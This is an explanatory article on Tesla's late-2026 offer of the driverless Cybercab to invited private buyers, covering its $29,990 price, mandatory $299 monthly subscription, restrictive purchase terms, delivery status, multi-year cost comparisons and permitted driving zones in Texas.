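# Tesla's November 2026 offer to sell the Cybercab to invited private buyers: price, subscription, limits and delivery

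## The Cybercab and what Tesla offered in November 2026

The Cybercab is a two-seat, self-driving electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla designed it for its ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, and people in Austin, Texas, have been able to book rides in it since September 2026. On 13 November 2026, Tesla began offering the car to private owners as well. Its Robotaxi account on X announced that Tesla was inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for "personal use" and showed screenshots of the order page, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). The price was $29,990, plus $299 a month for what Tesla calls the Autonomy Subscription. The car does not operate without the subscription, and it drives only inside zones that Tesla draws.

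Cybercabs were "not for sale to the public" when the Austin rides began ten weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing*; Tesla had only put up a web form for people who wanted to run a commercial fleet of them. In October, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said the company aimed to start public sales by the end of the year, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026). The November invitation began those sales on a small scale.

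### The car

Much of what Tesla has published about the Cybercab is written for passengers. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), dated 4 September, explains to Robotaxi customers how to board, buckle up and get out, but it also gives a fair picture of the car a private buyer would get. The car has two side-by-side seats behind a large central touchscreen, which riders use to control the doors, seats and climate and to start a trip. The doors swing outward and upward, and there is no glove box or front trunk.

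The rear trunk holds 20.2 cubic feet, according to Tesla, and up to 220 pounds, enough for two checked suitcases and two carry-ons. Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, gives 20.1 cubic feet. The car has no LATCH anchors, the standard metal fixings for child seats. The Robotaxi service also does not carry children under 13, but Tesla wrote that rule for its ride-hailing customers and could set a different one for owners.

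The battery and range figures come from a Tesla filing with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees range and efficiency ratings. InsideEVs' *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs* lists a 48 kilowatt-hour battery, which is small for a new electric car, and a weight of 3,113 pounds, the lightest of any electric car then on the US market. The filing's range of 418 miles is a laboratory result, and the EPA's consumer ratings are well below such results. InsideEVs adjusted it to about 293 miles, while CleanTechnica's *Tesla Cybercab Specs Are Public* (2026) estimates the range at around 300 miles or less. Other numbers that CleanTechnica took from the filing give a similar range. A battery of 326 volts and 146 ampere-hours stores about 47.6 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 288 miles at 165 watt-hours a mile. Either estimate is ample for a car that may not leave a metropolitan area.

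The filing also sets a maximum loaded weight of 3,730 pounds, which leaves 617 pounds for people and luggage. Two 200-pound adults and a full trunk use all of it.

Charging is the least settled part of the description. When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, unveiled the car in October 2024, he said it had no plug and would charge wirelessly (Dnistran, 2024, *Tesla's Robotaxi Won't Have A Charge Port. It's Wireless Charging Only*). But the production car has a charge port on the rear bumper below the trunk, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), which also tells firefighters and other rescue crews how to free a stuck cable.

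Charging from an ordinary home wall unit requires an onboard charger as well as a port. House wiring supplies alternating current (AC), but a battery stores direct current (DC), so most electric cars carry an onboard charger to convert it. Fast-charging stations do the conversion themselves and feed the battery directly. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *特斯拉Cybercab确认不支持交流充电，仅支持直流快充* that Kyle Conner, who reviews electric cars for the channel Out of Spec Reviews, wrote after trying a Cybercab in Austin that it has no onboard charger. If so, an ordinary garage wall unit cannot charge it, and the owner depends on DC fast chargers.

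Conner was talking about the fleet car, and added that Tesla might have to fit AC charging to a consumer version. Tesla's guide for rescue crews is consistent with his account. It lists the drive unit, the air-conditioning compressor and the charge port among the high-voltage parts outside the battery, but no onboard charger, though the list may not be complete. It is unclear from Tesla's guides whether private buyers' cars will have AC charging, so invited buyers would be wise to ask before paying the non-refundable deposit.

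### Driver assistance and a car without a driver

Tesla already sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for $99 a month on its other models. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human has to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and step in when it makes a mistake. TechSpot points out that an owner who cancels the subscription still has a normal car.

Engineers classify such systems from level 0 to level 5 on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. FSD is a level 2 system, which means it assists a human who remains responsible for the driving. Tesla classes the Cybercab at level 4. A level 4 system does all of the driving and needs no human to fall back on, but only within set conditions, such as a mapped area or certain weather. A level 5 car could go anywhere a person can drive. Some geographic limit is therefore to be expected of any level 4 car.

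People inside a Cybercab cannot steer it, but they can change the destination in the app or touch "Pull Over" on the screen. They can also press a Stop button between the ceiling lights, which stops the car, ends the ride and connects them to a Tesla support agent. In an emergency, they can pull the door lever all the way up. This opens the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane, or pull over if it is moving at highway speed. Fire crews at a crash scene first phone Tesla to have the car immobilized, and they use the same phone line to have the hood opened.

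Tesla says only that the Cybercab is "not typically equipped" with a steering wheel or pedals, and Potter mentions a hidden joystick control that has drawn federal scrutiny. Ordinary passengers cannot use such a control. Condon (2026), in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*, an Associated Press report on the Austin launch, reports that they have no way to take control in an emergency.

Most of the unusual terms in the offer follow from this. The software is an optional extra on a Model 3, but it replaces the driver in a Cybercab. If the owner cancels the subscription or Tesla suspends the account, the car cannot travel on public roads. If a friend's house is half a mile outside the supported zone, nobody can drive the car the rest of the way. Insurers that price policies by the driver's record have no such record to use. Some federal safety standards assume that a car has a brake pedal, which the Cybercab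 lacks, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is examining how Tesla certified it.

Other terms do not follow from the design. An owner could lend a car without pedals to a neighbor, or sell it to a stranger, as easily as any other car, provided the new user had a subscription. Tesla's restrictions on resale, lending and earning money with the car are business decisions.

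### The Robotaxi service at the time of the offer

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, wrote on X that a private Cybercab will work without supervision in all the same locations as the Robotaxi service, Claims Journal reported. Buyers can therefore learn a good deal about the car from the state of that service.

Tesla started the service in Austin in June 2025 with Model Y cars, which have the usual controls. Condon writes that the first cars carried safety drivers who could take over, which is more exact than the Reuters report's description of the service as unsupervised from that date. Dallas and Houston followed in April 2026 and Miami in July. By mid-November the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules still require a human to supervise.

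The Cybercab joined the fleet much later and only in Austin, where Tesla put it into service on 3 September 2026 and held an invitation-only party that evening. Axios found only 45 Cybercabs on the Texas register at the time, in a statewide fleet of 420 robotaxis. By 15 November, TechSpot cited a count of 278 Cybercabs in operation, about 40% of Tesla's fleet, which implies roughly 700 vehicles in total. That count comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website, and the September number came from vehicle registrations, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate, though the fleet clearly grew fast. It remained small beside that of Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States, which Condon put at more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities in early September.

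Dallas became the second city with Cybercab service only after the offer had gone out. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, reported the launch there on 19 November and noted that riders in the remaining cities still got a Model Y. When the first invitations arrived, the Cybercab had therefore carried public passengers for about ten weeks, all in Austin. Elluswamy's statement covers several cities where no Cybercab had yet joined the service. Model Y robotaxis had been driving in those cities with Tesla's software, which is relevant experience, but the Model Y is a different vehicle and has a steering wheel.

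Tesla has built factory capacity for 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to Axios, several hundred times the number then on the road, so supply does not appear to be the constraint. Tesla has not said how many will go to private buyers and how many to its own fleet.

### The documents behind the terms

The terms of the sale come from four documents, and the public knows some of them much better than others.

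There is little doubt about the Cybercab's price, monthly fee, deposit or place of delivery, because Tesla published screenshots of the invitation email and the order page in its announcement on X. Potter quotes the email's central lines: "Only available in supported service areas. Subscription required for operation." Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, took the price, fee, deposit and delivery in Austin from the order page on the day of the announcement.

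The subscription terms, the contract for the monthly service, reached a wider public through press summaries over the following days. TechSpot reported the rules on price increases and refunds, and Potter reported the clause that lets Tesla suspend autonomous driving when an owner breaks the agreement.

The news site Axios obtained a copy of the purchase agreement, the contract for the car itself. Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, described its main restrictions on 18 November, five days after the announcement. They include the harshest terms of the offer, among them a penalty of at least $50,000 for an unauthorized resale. Muller writes of "initial sales agreements", in the plural, and does not say which document contains each clause, so some of the owner's duties may belong to the subscription terms instead. Because these agreements are "initial", Tesla may well offer later buyers a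 different contract.

| Term | What Tesla offers or requires | Document | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order | Customers with an invitation from Tesla | Invitation email | TechSpot |
| Price | $29,990 before taxes | Order page | Potter |
| Autonomy Subscription | $299 a month, first month included | Order page | Klender |
| Deposit | $1,000, non-refundable | Order page | Klender |
| Delivery | December 2026, without a guarantee | Order page | TechSpot |
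| Where the car drives | Supported service areas, which Tesla can change | Invitation email, subscription terms | Potter |
| Fee increases | Allowed on 30 days' notice | Subscription terms | TechSpot |
| Suspension | Tesla may switch off autonomous driving after a breach | Subscription terms | Potter |
| Resale | Only with Tesla's permission; penalty of at least $50,000 | Purchase agreement | Muller |
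| Lending | Owner must generally ride along; Tesla can allow exceptions | Purchase agreement | Muller |
| Paid rides and deliveries | Only with Tesla's authorization | Purchase agreement | Muller |
| Insurance | Owner must obtain it | Purchase agreement | Muller |

The reports differ on paid rides. TechSpot writes that the purchase terms rule out all ride-hailing and delivery work, including on Tesla's own network, while Muller writes that the terms ban it unless Tesla authorizes it. Muller's account is safer to rely on because it is based on the agreements Axios obtained. Under either account, an owner who takes delivery in December could not earn money with the car without Tesla's prior agreement.

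## Who was invited, the deposit and the delivery date

Tesla has no public page for ordering a Cybercab for personal use. It wrote in the invitation email that "initial availability is limited," TechSpot reports, but has not given a number. It also has not explained who gets an invitation or how, according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Cybercab goes on sale for ‘personal use’*.

### The first invitations

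After Moravy gave the year-end target on Tesla's 21 October earnings call, Musk lowered expectations, saying that Tesla would keep the vast majority of Cybercabs and that the first private customers would more or less be beta testers, according to Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* reports that Tesla called the first deliveries "small" and describes them as a pilot to study how ownership and delivery work once cars leave the company's control.

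Tesla has not confirmed any criteria for the November invitations, so its reasons for choosing particular buyers are guesswork. A company running a pilot might want customers who live near a service center, who will put up with faults and report them, or who will bring friendly publicity. When the Cybercab entered service in Austin in September, Tesla turned the media away, and the first accounts came from "hand-picked Tesla superfans", according to *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* (Dow, 2026), an article sharply critical of the company.

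The best-known invitee is Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube as MKBHD. He posted on X that he had an invitation, and on 14 November he shared a screenshot of his confirmed order, according to Malik (2026), in *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet*. In 2024 he had promised to shave his head if Tesla sold the car for under $30,000 before 2027, and TechRadar suspects that this is why Tesla invited him. His invitation may therefore have been a special case, and it is not enough to show whether Tesla favored existing owners, regular Robotaxi riders or people with large audiences.

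TechSpot writes that buyers must live in a city where Tesla runs its Robotaxi service, but Tesla confirmed Brownlee's order even though he is based in New Jersey, far from any of those cities. "It's a paperweight if I take this thing home," he wrote. Malik reports that orders can only go to five Texas cities: Austin, Houston, Dallas, Fort Worth and San Antonio. So Tesla seems to check where the car is going, at least at the ordering stage, and may not require the buyer to live there. Or Tesla may have made an exception for a famous customer. Malik could not establish where Brownlee's car would go.

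### The separate form for commercial buyers

People who want to earn money with a Cybercab have to use the web form Tesla put up on 3 September, the day of the Austin launch. It has fields for company details and a region, and four categories: buying fleet vehicles, "mobility hubs" and infrastructure, event collaboration, and "other" (Alvarez, 2026, *Here's the form where you can order a Cybercab fleet from Tesla*). Alvarez takes the second category to mean Tesla is looking for partners with places to park, charge and service the cars.

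A commercial buyer can ask for just one car. On its support page, Tesla directs anyone who wants "a fleet or an individual Cybercab vehicle for commercial purposes" to the form and promises that a representative will get in touch. The two routes therefore differ in the buyer's intended use, and someone who hopes to run a single Cybercab as a taxi would use the commercial one.

The form gave no price, delivery date or minimum fleet size, so applicants learn the terms only if Tesla follows up. Invited private buyers, by contrast, see a price and a delivery month before paying anything. Dow calls the form the first step towards letting outsiders make money with Tesla's driving software. The form didn't help people who had already bought FSD for their own Teslas and were still waiting to rent those cars out as robotaxis.

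### The order and the deposit

The non-refundable $1,000 deposit "locks in a build slot", in Potter's words, with a December delivery window that Tesla does not guarantee.

Klender saw Austin given as the delivery location on the order page, which fits Malik's list of five Texas cities if deliveries start in Austin and the other four follow. The list includes no Florida cities, although Tesla runs its Robotaxi service in Miami, Orlando and Tampa. A Miami buyer would apparently have to take delivery in Texas and pay to have the car trucked home, because a Cybercab cannot drive itself between service areas.

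Cybercab buyers lose their $1,000 deposit if they withdraw. Tesla also took $1,000 in advance for the Model 3, but that payment only reserved a place in the queue. The reservation agreement stated that it was not a sales contract, and customers who changed their minds got a full refund, Teslarati reported at the time.

Buyers who ordered in mid-November learned only on 3 December, when Musk mentioned it to shareholders, that Tesla had not finished the software a private owner needs. Any who would rather wait for a finished product have to give up the $1,000 deposit.

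### Tesla's ordinary order agreement

Tesla's *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, the contract for its other cars, also lets the company keep the buyer's money after a cancellation. Tesla considers the order fee "earned" as soon as the customer submits the order. If the customer cancels, Tesla keeps the fee as liquidated damages, a sum that both sides accept in advance as a fair estimate of the seller's loss. This also gives the buyer some protection, since a buyer who cancels normally loses only the order fee and any transportation fee already paid.

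Tesla's obligations under the agreement are much lighter than the customer's. Any delivery date is "only an estimate", so a late delivery is not by itself a breach. Even if Tesla breaks the agreement, the customer's only remedy under it is a refund of the fees, so a buyer who sold an old car in expectation of the new one could not recover the cost of a rental. Tesla may also cancel an order if it discontinues the product, in which case it refunds the fee.

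Once the car is ready, Tesla expects the customer to collect it within three days of the date Tesla gives. If the customer has not collected it within 14 days of Tesla's first attempt to notify them, Tesla may cancel the order and keep the fee. It may also do so if it believes the customer ordered the car to resell it.

The agreement sets a limit on delays only for New York residents, who can cancel and get a full refund if the car is more than 30 days late, unless they caused the delay. For a car due on 31 December, that right would begin at the end of January 2027. The first Cybercabs are going to Texas, for which the agreement has no such limit.

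Two other clauses would affect people who ordered in November, if Tesla included them in the Cybercab contract. One makes the written agreement override earlier statements about the car, including spoken ones. Musk wrote on X on 14 November that the Cybercab would be available nationwide as regulators approve it, but a buyer could not treat that post as a term of the sale under this clause. The other clause sends most disputes to a private arbitrator and rules out class actions. Customers can opt out by sending a letter within 30 days of signing, or by 14 December for someone who signed on 14 November. The letter must include the car's identification number, which a buyer still waiting for delivery may not have.

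It is only partly clear how much of this applies to the Cybercab. The version of the ordinary agreement that Tesla was using in 2026 dates from September 2022 and does not mention the car. Two of its main rules certainly have equivalents in the Cybercab offer: Tesla keeps the deposit, and it does not guarantee the delivery date. A third rule probably has one too. Buyers of other Teslas already agree that Tesla may locate a car and disable it remotely if they default, for example by giving false information in the order. Muller reports that Tesla can also disable a Cybercab, but mentions this in connection with unauthorized resale.

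It is not known whether the Cybercab contract also contains the 14-day collection rule, the refund for a discontinued product, the limit on what a buyer can recover, the New York provision or the arbitration clause. Tesla may have added a Cybercab section to its standard contract, as it once did for the Cybertruck. A passage headed "For Cybertruck Only" appeared in the order agreements for the Model 3 and Model Y, according to Teslarati. Tesla removed it after press coverage. If the Cybercab agreement has the same structure, most of the ordinary clauses probably carry over. But Tesla could just as well have written a new contract, since the Cybercab differs so much from its other cars.

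The refund clause could matter most to an early buyer. Tesla's ordinary agreement promises a refund if a product is discontinued, and that clause would come closest to covering a buyer if NHTSA's inquiry stopped sales before the car arrived. An invited customer can check for the clause before paying.

### Deliveries as of early December

As of 5 December 2026, no private buyer is reported to have received a Cybercab. Malik noted on 14 November that Tesla had delivered none, and Renesis (2026), in *Marques Brownlee shares an update on his Tesla Cybercab order*, found the same on 23 November. No second round of invitations has been reported either.

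The latest information comes from Tesla's shareholder meeting in Austin on 3 December. Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and expand sales sometime in 2027, according to *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* (Levin). *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business paper National Business Daily, also says he planned to sell a small number in December.

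Tesla has kept its December target, but for very few cars. It has not disclosed how many people have paid the deposit. If more than "a few" have, some customers with a December delivery window will wait into 2027, and the terms give them no obvious claim against Tesla for the delay.

Tesla told visitors from the YouTube channel Munro Live that it was building Cybercabs faster than it could put them into its Robotaxi service, and that the production line did not run every day, Malik reports. But the software for private owners is not ready. Musk told shareholders that Tesla had not finished what an individual needs to use the car and "not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". Tesla can send staff to a stranded car in its own fleet. A private owner cannot move a stranded Cybercab out of the way, so the car must get going again by itself or with Tesla's help.

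Musk expected this software in "a week or two", about 10 to 17 December. That would leave two to three weeks to hand over the first cars before the end of the year, enough for a few deliveries if there are no delays. His estimates are often too early. In January he expected European and Chinese approval of FSD in February, and at the December meeting he was still hoping for both by the end of the month, as 刘 reports. Those approvals depended on foreign regulators, though, while Tesla develops the Cybercab software itself.

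## The price and the monthly subscription

The $29,990 price covers the car and the first month of the Autonomy Subscription. At that price, the Cybercab is the cheapest vehicle Tesla has ever sold, according to *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers'* (Levin). It costs less than the most basic Model 3 (Anderson, 2026, *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990*). It also costs $10,000 less than the cheapest Model Y, which starts at $39,990 according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has A Very Steep Monthly Ownership Cost You Can't Avoid* (Greenbaum, 2026).

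The buyer also pays taxes and covers charging, insurance and registration. Potter and Anderson mention only taxes as an addition to the Cybercab's price, so it is unclear whether Tesla also charges a transportation fee, as it can for its other cars. If the $1,000 deposit counts toward the price, as deposits normally do, the buyer owes $28,990 plus tax when the car arrives.

### What the subscription covers

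The owner pays $299 a month from the second month. Published descriptions of what the fee covers differ in detail. TechSpot lists autonomous driving, maintenance and towing. Muller, working from the sales agreements, lists autonomous driving, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacements.

The two lists are compatible. Towing is a form of roadside assistance, and Muller describes tires and windshields as part of maintenance. TechSpot's shorter list leaves out only connectivity, the car's mobile data link. Muller's list is the better guide because it is more detailed and comes from the contracts.

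Muller doesn't mention any limits on the tires and windshields, such as how often Tesla would replace a tire or whether it would cover pothole damage as well as wear. "Routine" probably excludes crash damage, which would be left to the insurance that owners have to buy themselves.

Tesla has sold a similar bundle before, called the Luxe Package. Under Tesla's terms, it includes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Premium Connectivity, a maintenance plan, protection plans for wheels, tires and windshield, and free use of Tesla's Supercharger fast chargers. The package came with 2026 Model S and Model X cars and lasted four years, according to *Tesla Windshield Protection Plan*, a page by the accessories seller Basenor. Neither Muller nor TechSpot mentions free charging for the Cybercab, which matters if private owners turn out to depend on fast chargers.

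Energy should be one of the smaller costs. At the 165 watt-hours a mile implied by Tesla's EPA filing, driving 10,000 miles a year would take 1,650 kilowatt-hours. That would cost $660 a year, or $55 a month, at an assumed fast-charging price of 40 cents a kilowatt-hour. At an assumed home rate of 15 cents, it would cost about $21 a month. Charging losses would add a little to both figures.

### Billing and price increases

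TechSpot reports that Tesla can raise the fee on 30 days' notice and that owners who keep using the service after a change are considered to have agreed to it. Owners get no partial refund for the rest of a month, whether they cancel or Tesla cuts off their access. If Tesla ended the service ten days into a 30-day month, the owner would lose about $200 of the $299 already paid.

These rules are similar to those for Tesla's other subscriptions. In its agreement for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla promises one month's notice of a price change and does not refund partial months after a cancellation. It may also suspend the service if the customer stops paying or uses it for anything "unauthorized or inappropriate". The agreement for Premium Connectivity has the same terms.

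If Tesla raises the price, a Cybercab owner has 30 days to decide whether to pay more or park the car, a choice that no FSD customer faces. The owner cannot simply sell the car either, because resale requires Tesla's permission.

None of the reported terms limits increases in the monthly subscription fee. A rise of $50 a month after the first year would add $2,400 to the cost of owning the car for five years, and the owner would have no contractual ground to object.

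The FSD agreement also limits Tesla's liability in a dispute to one monthly payment. If the Cybercab's subscription terms contain the same clause, an owner whose car was unusable for weeks because of a fault in the service could recover at most $299. Invited buyers may want to check for the clause, since it would matter much more for the Cybercab than for an optional feature like FSD.

### Musk's figure of $115

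On 14 November, the day after Tesla announced the fee, Elon Musk wrote in a reply on X that it was too high and should match what owners of other Teslas pay for FSD and connectivity together, about $115 a month. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 published a translation of the reply in *马斯克称Cybercab每月299美元自动驾驶订阅费太高*. TechSpot and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, also reported that he considers the fee too high.

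Lowering the fee to $115 would cut it by more than 60%. Tesla had not done so by 22 November, when Greenbaum still gave the price as $299, and no cut has been reported since. A buyer who orders now agrees to pay $299. Musk called his own company's new price too high but left it in place, which is odd. Tesla may plan to lower the fee when sales widen, or Musk may have been thinking aloud.

His figure roughly matches Tesla's other prices. FSD costs $99 a month and Premium Connectivity $9.99, a total of $108.99, according to Schock (2026) on the German site SmartHome Kompass. But those two products don't include maintenance, tires, windshields or towing. If Tesla charged $115 and kept the present coverage, it would be charging about $6 a month for all the upkeep. It could also lower the fee and bill for upkeep separately, but then the owner would save less than the $184 a month that the two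 prices suggest.

Musk has said that the price of an FSD subscription will rise as the software becomes more capable, according to Teslarati's *Tesla starts removing outright Full Self Driving purchase option*. A Cybercab fee tied to the FSD price could therefore start at $115 and increase later.

### The cost over several years

Because the first month is included, the total cost of the car and the subscription is:

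price + (months − 1) × monthly fee

At $299 a month, the total over five years is $29,990 + 59 × $299 = $47,631, or about $794 a month. The table also shows the cost at Musk's figure, assuming Tesla charged it from the second month and changed nothing else.

| Period | Total at $299 | Average per month | Total at $115 | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40,455 | $1,124 | $34,015 | $945 |
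| 5 years | $47,631 | $794 | $36,775 | $613 |
| 10 years | $65,571 | $546 | $43,675 | $364 |

TechSpot and Potter reach the same totals, rounded to $47,600 for five years and $65,600 for ten. The totals exclude taxes, registration, energy, insurance and any loan interest. They are also based on a constant fee, which is a risky assumption over ten years because Tesla can easily change it.

The monthly averages include no resale value. If the owner could sell the car for $10,000 after five years, the average would fall from $794 to $627. Nobody knows yet what a used Cybercab will sell for, because there is no second-hand market, Tesla has to approve each sale, and the next owner will also need a subscription. The resale price will depend partly on the subscription fee at the time, since a buyer will offer less for the car if the fee is $299 a month than if it is $115.

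At the current fee, an owner's subscription payments would add up to more than the purchase price after about eight and a half years.

### Comparison with a Model 3 or Model Y

TechSpot correctly notes that the Cybercab's five-year total of about $47,600 is more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y, either of which can drive anywhere in the country. However, the Cybercab total includes five years of software and upkeep, while the Model 3 and Model Y figures cover only the purchase.

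A closer comparison gives the other car the same things as far as possible. New buyers can get FSD only by subscription, because Tesla no longer sells it for a single payment, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Latest FSD Transfer Shenanigans Show The Tough Choice Electric Truck Buyers* (2026) explains. Sixty months at $99 cost $5,940. Premium Connectivity at $9.99 adds $599. With the cheapest Model Y, the five-year sums are:

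| | Cybercab | Model Y with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $29,990 | $39,990 |
| Driving software | $17,641 | $5,940 |
| Connectivity | Included above | $599 |
| Maintenance, tires, windshield, towing | Included above | Extra |
| Five-year total | $47,631 | $46,529 plus upkeep |

Over five years, the Cybercab costs $1,102 more than the Model Y, or about $18 a month, before counting the Model Y owner's spending on maintenance, tires, glass and towing. If that spending exceeds $1,102, the Cybercab is cheaper. A single set of tires could cost most of that amount. Basenor puts Tesla's windshield plan for the much larger Cybertruck at $420 a year, or $2,100 over five years.

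The Model 3 is normally cheaper than the Model Y, so it should compare better with the Cybercab. At a price of $37,000, a Model 3 with FSD and connectivity would cost $43,539 over five years. That is $4,092 less than the Cybercab, so the Model 3 would stay cheaper if its upkeep came to less than $68 a month. Without upkeep, the two cars would cost the same if the Model 3's price were about $41,100. On these figures the Model 3 is probably still cheaper, but by far less than the press comparison implies.

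Buyers who don't want driver assistance would pay $39,990 plus upkeep for a Model Y without FSD. For them, TechSpot's point holds: the Cybercab costs $7,641 more before upkeep. If the fee were $115, the Cybercab's five-year total would be $36,775, less than the purchase price of the Model Y alone.

Resale value could outweigh all of this. A Model Y owner can sell to anyone in the country. If the Model Y kept $5,000 more of its value than the Cybercab over five years, it would be the cheaper car even with substantial upkeep costs.

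A price comparison also leaves out differences between the cars. The Model Y has five seats and goes where its driver wants, but only the Cybercab lets its owner read or sleep on the way. A Model Y with FSD is no substitute at any price for someone who cannot drive.

### Comparison with Robotaxi rides

For that person, the closest alternative is Tesla's Robotaxi service, which covers the same areas. A passenger pays only for the rides and doesn't have to insure or charge a car.

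The $794 would pay for 79 rides a month at an average fare of $10, or 39 at $20. These fares are examples, not Tesla's prices, which vary with the trip. Readers in the service cities can get a more accurate number by dividing $794 by the fare the app quotes for their usual trip.

Someone who commutes by Cybercab 20 days a month takes 40 rides, and owning the car costs $19.85 per ride before energy and insurance. If the average Robotaxi fare is lower than that, using Robotaxi is cheaper than owning. The break-even fare is $39.70 at 20 rides a month and $7.94 at 100.

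| Rides per month | Break-even fare at $299 | Break-even fare at $115 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $39.70 | $30.65 |
| 40 | $19.85 | $15.32 |
| 60 | $13.23 | $10.22 |
| 100 | $7.94 | $6.13 |

Resale value would lower these figures, and energy and insurance would raise them. Ownership makes financial sense mainly for people who take several rides a day or whose regular trips are long enough to be expensive. Others would be paying for the convenience of a car that isn't serving other riders and in which they can leave their things. Under the terms, owners cannot offset the cost by selling rides unless Tesla authorizes them.

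### Is the fee reasonable?

Most of the criticism concerns what happens when an owner stops paying. Anderson calls a Cybercab without a subscription an "expensive paperweight" and compares the arrangement to an episode of *Black Mirror*. Greenbaum thinks it blurs the distinction between a car and a paid AI service such as ChatGPT. In Creative Bloq's *The Tesla Cybercab sounds like the ultimate subscription trap*, Joe Foley groups it with other unpopular car subscriptions, including BMW's $18 a month for heated seats and a Mercedes plan that charged for faster acceleration.

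Those precedents are less comparable to the Cybercab subscription than they look, and Foley admits that the car is a "different beast". A seat heater is already in the car when the customer buys it, and leaving it switched on costs the manufacturer practically nothing. A driverless car has running costs every month, because Tesla has to update the software, pay for the data link, staff the support line and tow the car when it fails.

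Including upkeep in the monthly fee also has some advantages. The owner gets a predictable bill, and a driverless car is less likely to go out on bald tires if replacing them costs the owner nothing extra. Since Tesla pays for repairs and towing out of a fixed fee, it has a reason to build a car that rarely needs them.

A monthly charge is easy to defend, and $299 may be close to a reasonable price for driving and upkeep together. It is about $190 more than FSD and connectivity cost on another Tesla. That $190 has to cover tires, glass, servicing and towing, as well as software that drives the car itself instead of assisting a driver. Tesla has not published a breakdown, and Musk's remark makes $299 harder to justify.

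The lack of any limit on future increases is harder to defend. The threat of cancellation usually limits what a company can charge for a subscription, but a Cybercab owner who cancels loses the use of a $29,990 car. Tesla has reasons to avoid a steep increase, which would put off new buyers and push owners back toward Robotaxi rides, though it sets those fares too. A fixed fee for the first few years, or a cap on annual increases, would protect early buyers at little cost to Tesla if it really intends to bring the price down.

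## Where the car is allowed to drive

The Cybercab drives only inside a boundary that Tesla sets. Tesla's Robotaxi service works the same way. The app shows riders a map of the service area when they enter a destination, according to Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*. Both the pickup point and the destination must be inside that area.

Tesla has not published equivalent instructions for owners, but a private Cybercab presumably also needs a starting point, a destination and a usable route between them, all within one zone. The home address matters most, because an owner who lives outside the zone could not keep the car at home, while a gym outside it would only rule out trips to the gym.

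### Which cities count

Press reports seem to disagree about where a private owner can use the car. Potter lists eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Malik says orders are limited to the five Texas cities. Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached*, says the offer is open to a select few in the Austin area. Anderson notes that Cybercabs had run only in Texas, while Model Ys served the Florida cities.

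These accounts mostly describe different things. Potter's list shows where Tesla runs its Robotaxi service, Malik's shows where a buyer can have a car sent, and Anderson was writing about the cars Tesla already had on the road. The table sets Malik's list beside Kothari's reports on where Cybercabs carry passengers, as of 5 December:

| City | Cybercabs in the Robotaxi service | Open to private orders, according to Malik |
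|---|---|---|
| Austin | Since 3 September | Yes |
| Dallas | Since 19 November | Yes |
| Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio | No, Model Y only | Yes |
| Miami | Planned for 10 December | No |
| Orlando, Tampa | No, Model Y only | No |

The best evidence on where a private car may drive is Elluswamy's statement that it will drive unsupervised wherever the Robotaxi service does. By his account, this covers all eight cities. The San Francisco Bay Area is not included, because a human supervises the cars there and a Cybercab has no controls for a supervisor to use.

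For the first buyers, the offer is apparently limited to Texas. The phrase "supported service areas" in Tesla's email names no city, so it doesn't confirm or rule this out.

It is unclear whether Tesla will activate a private Cybercab in a city where its own Cybercabs do not yet carry passengers. This matters most to buyers in Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio, who can apparently order the car but would be among the first people to ride in one there. Cybercabs had at least been seen testing in Houston by late October, according to *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

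### The size of the zones

Austin has by far the largest zone of the Texas cities with published figures. It covered 20 square miles when the service began in June 2025 and about 245 by April 2026, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026). Teslarati put it at 288 square miles in late August, just before the first Cybercab rides. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) reported on 3 December that the zone had reached 443 square miles in November and 689 at the start of December.

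Almost all of the area added in December is in the north, where the zone now includes Round Rock and reaches Leander and the edge of Georgetown. The November expansion had already extended the zone east to Manor, west to Lakeway and southwest to the TX-45 toll road.

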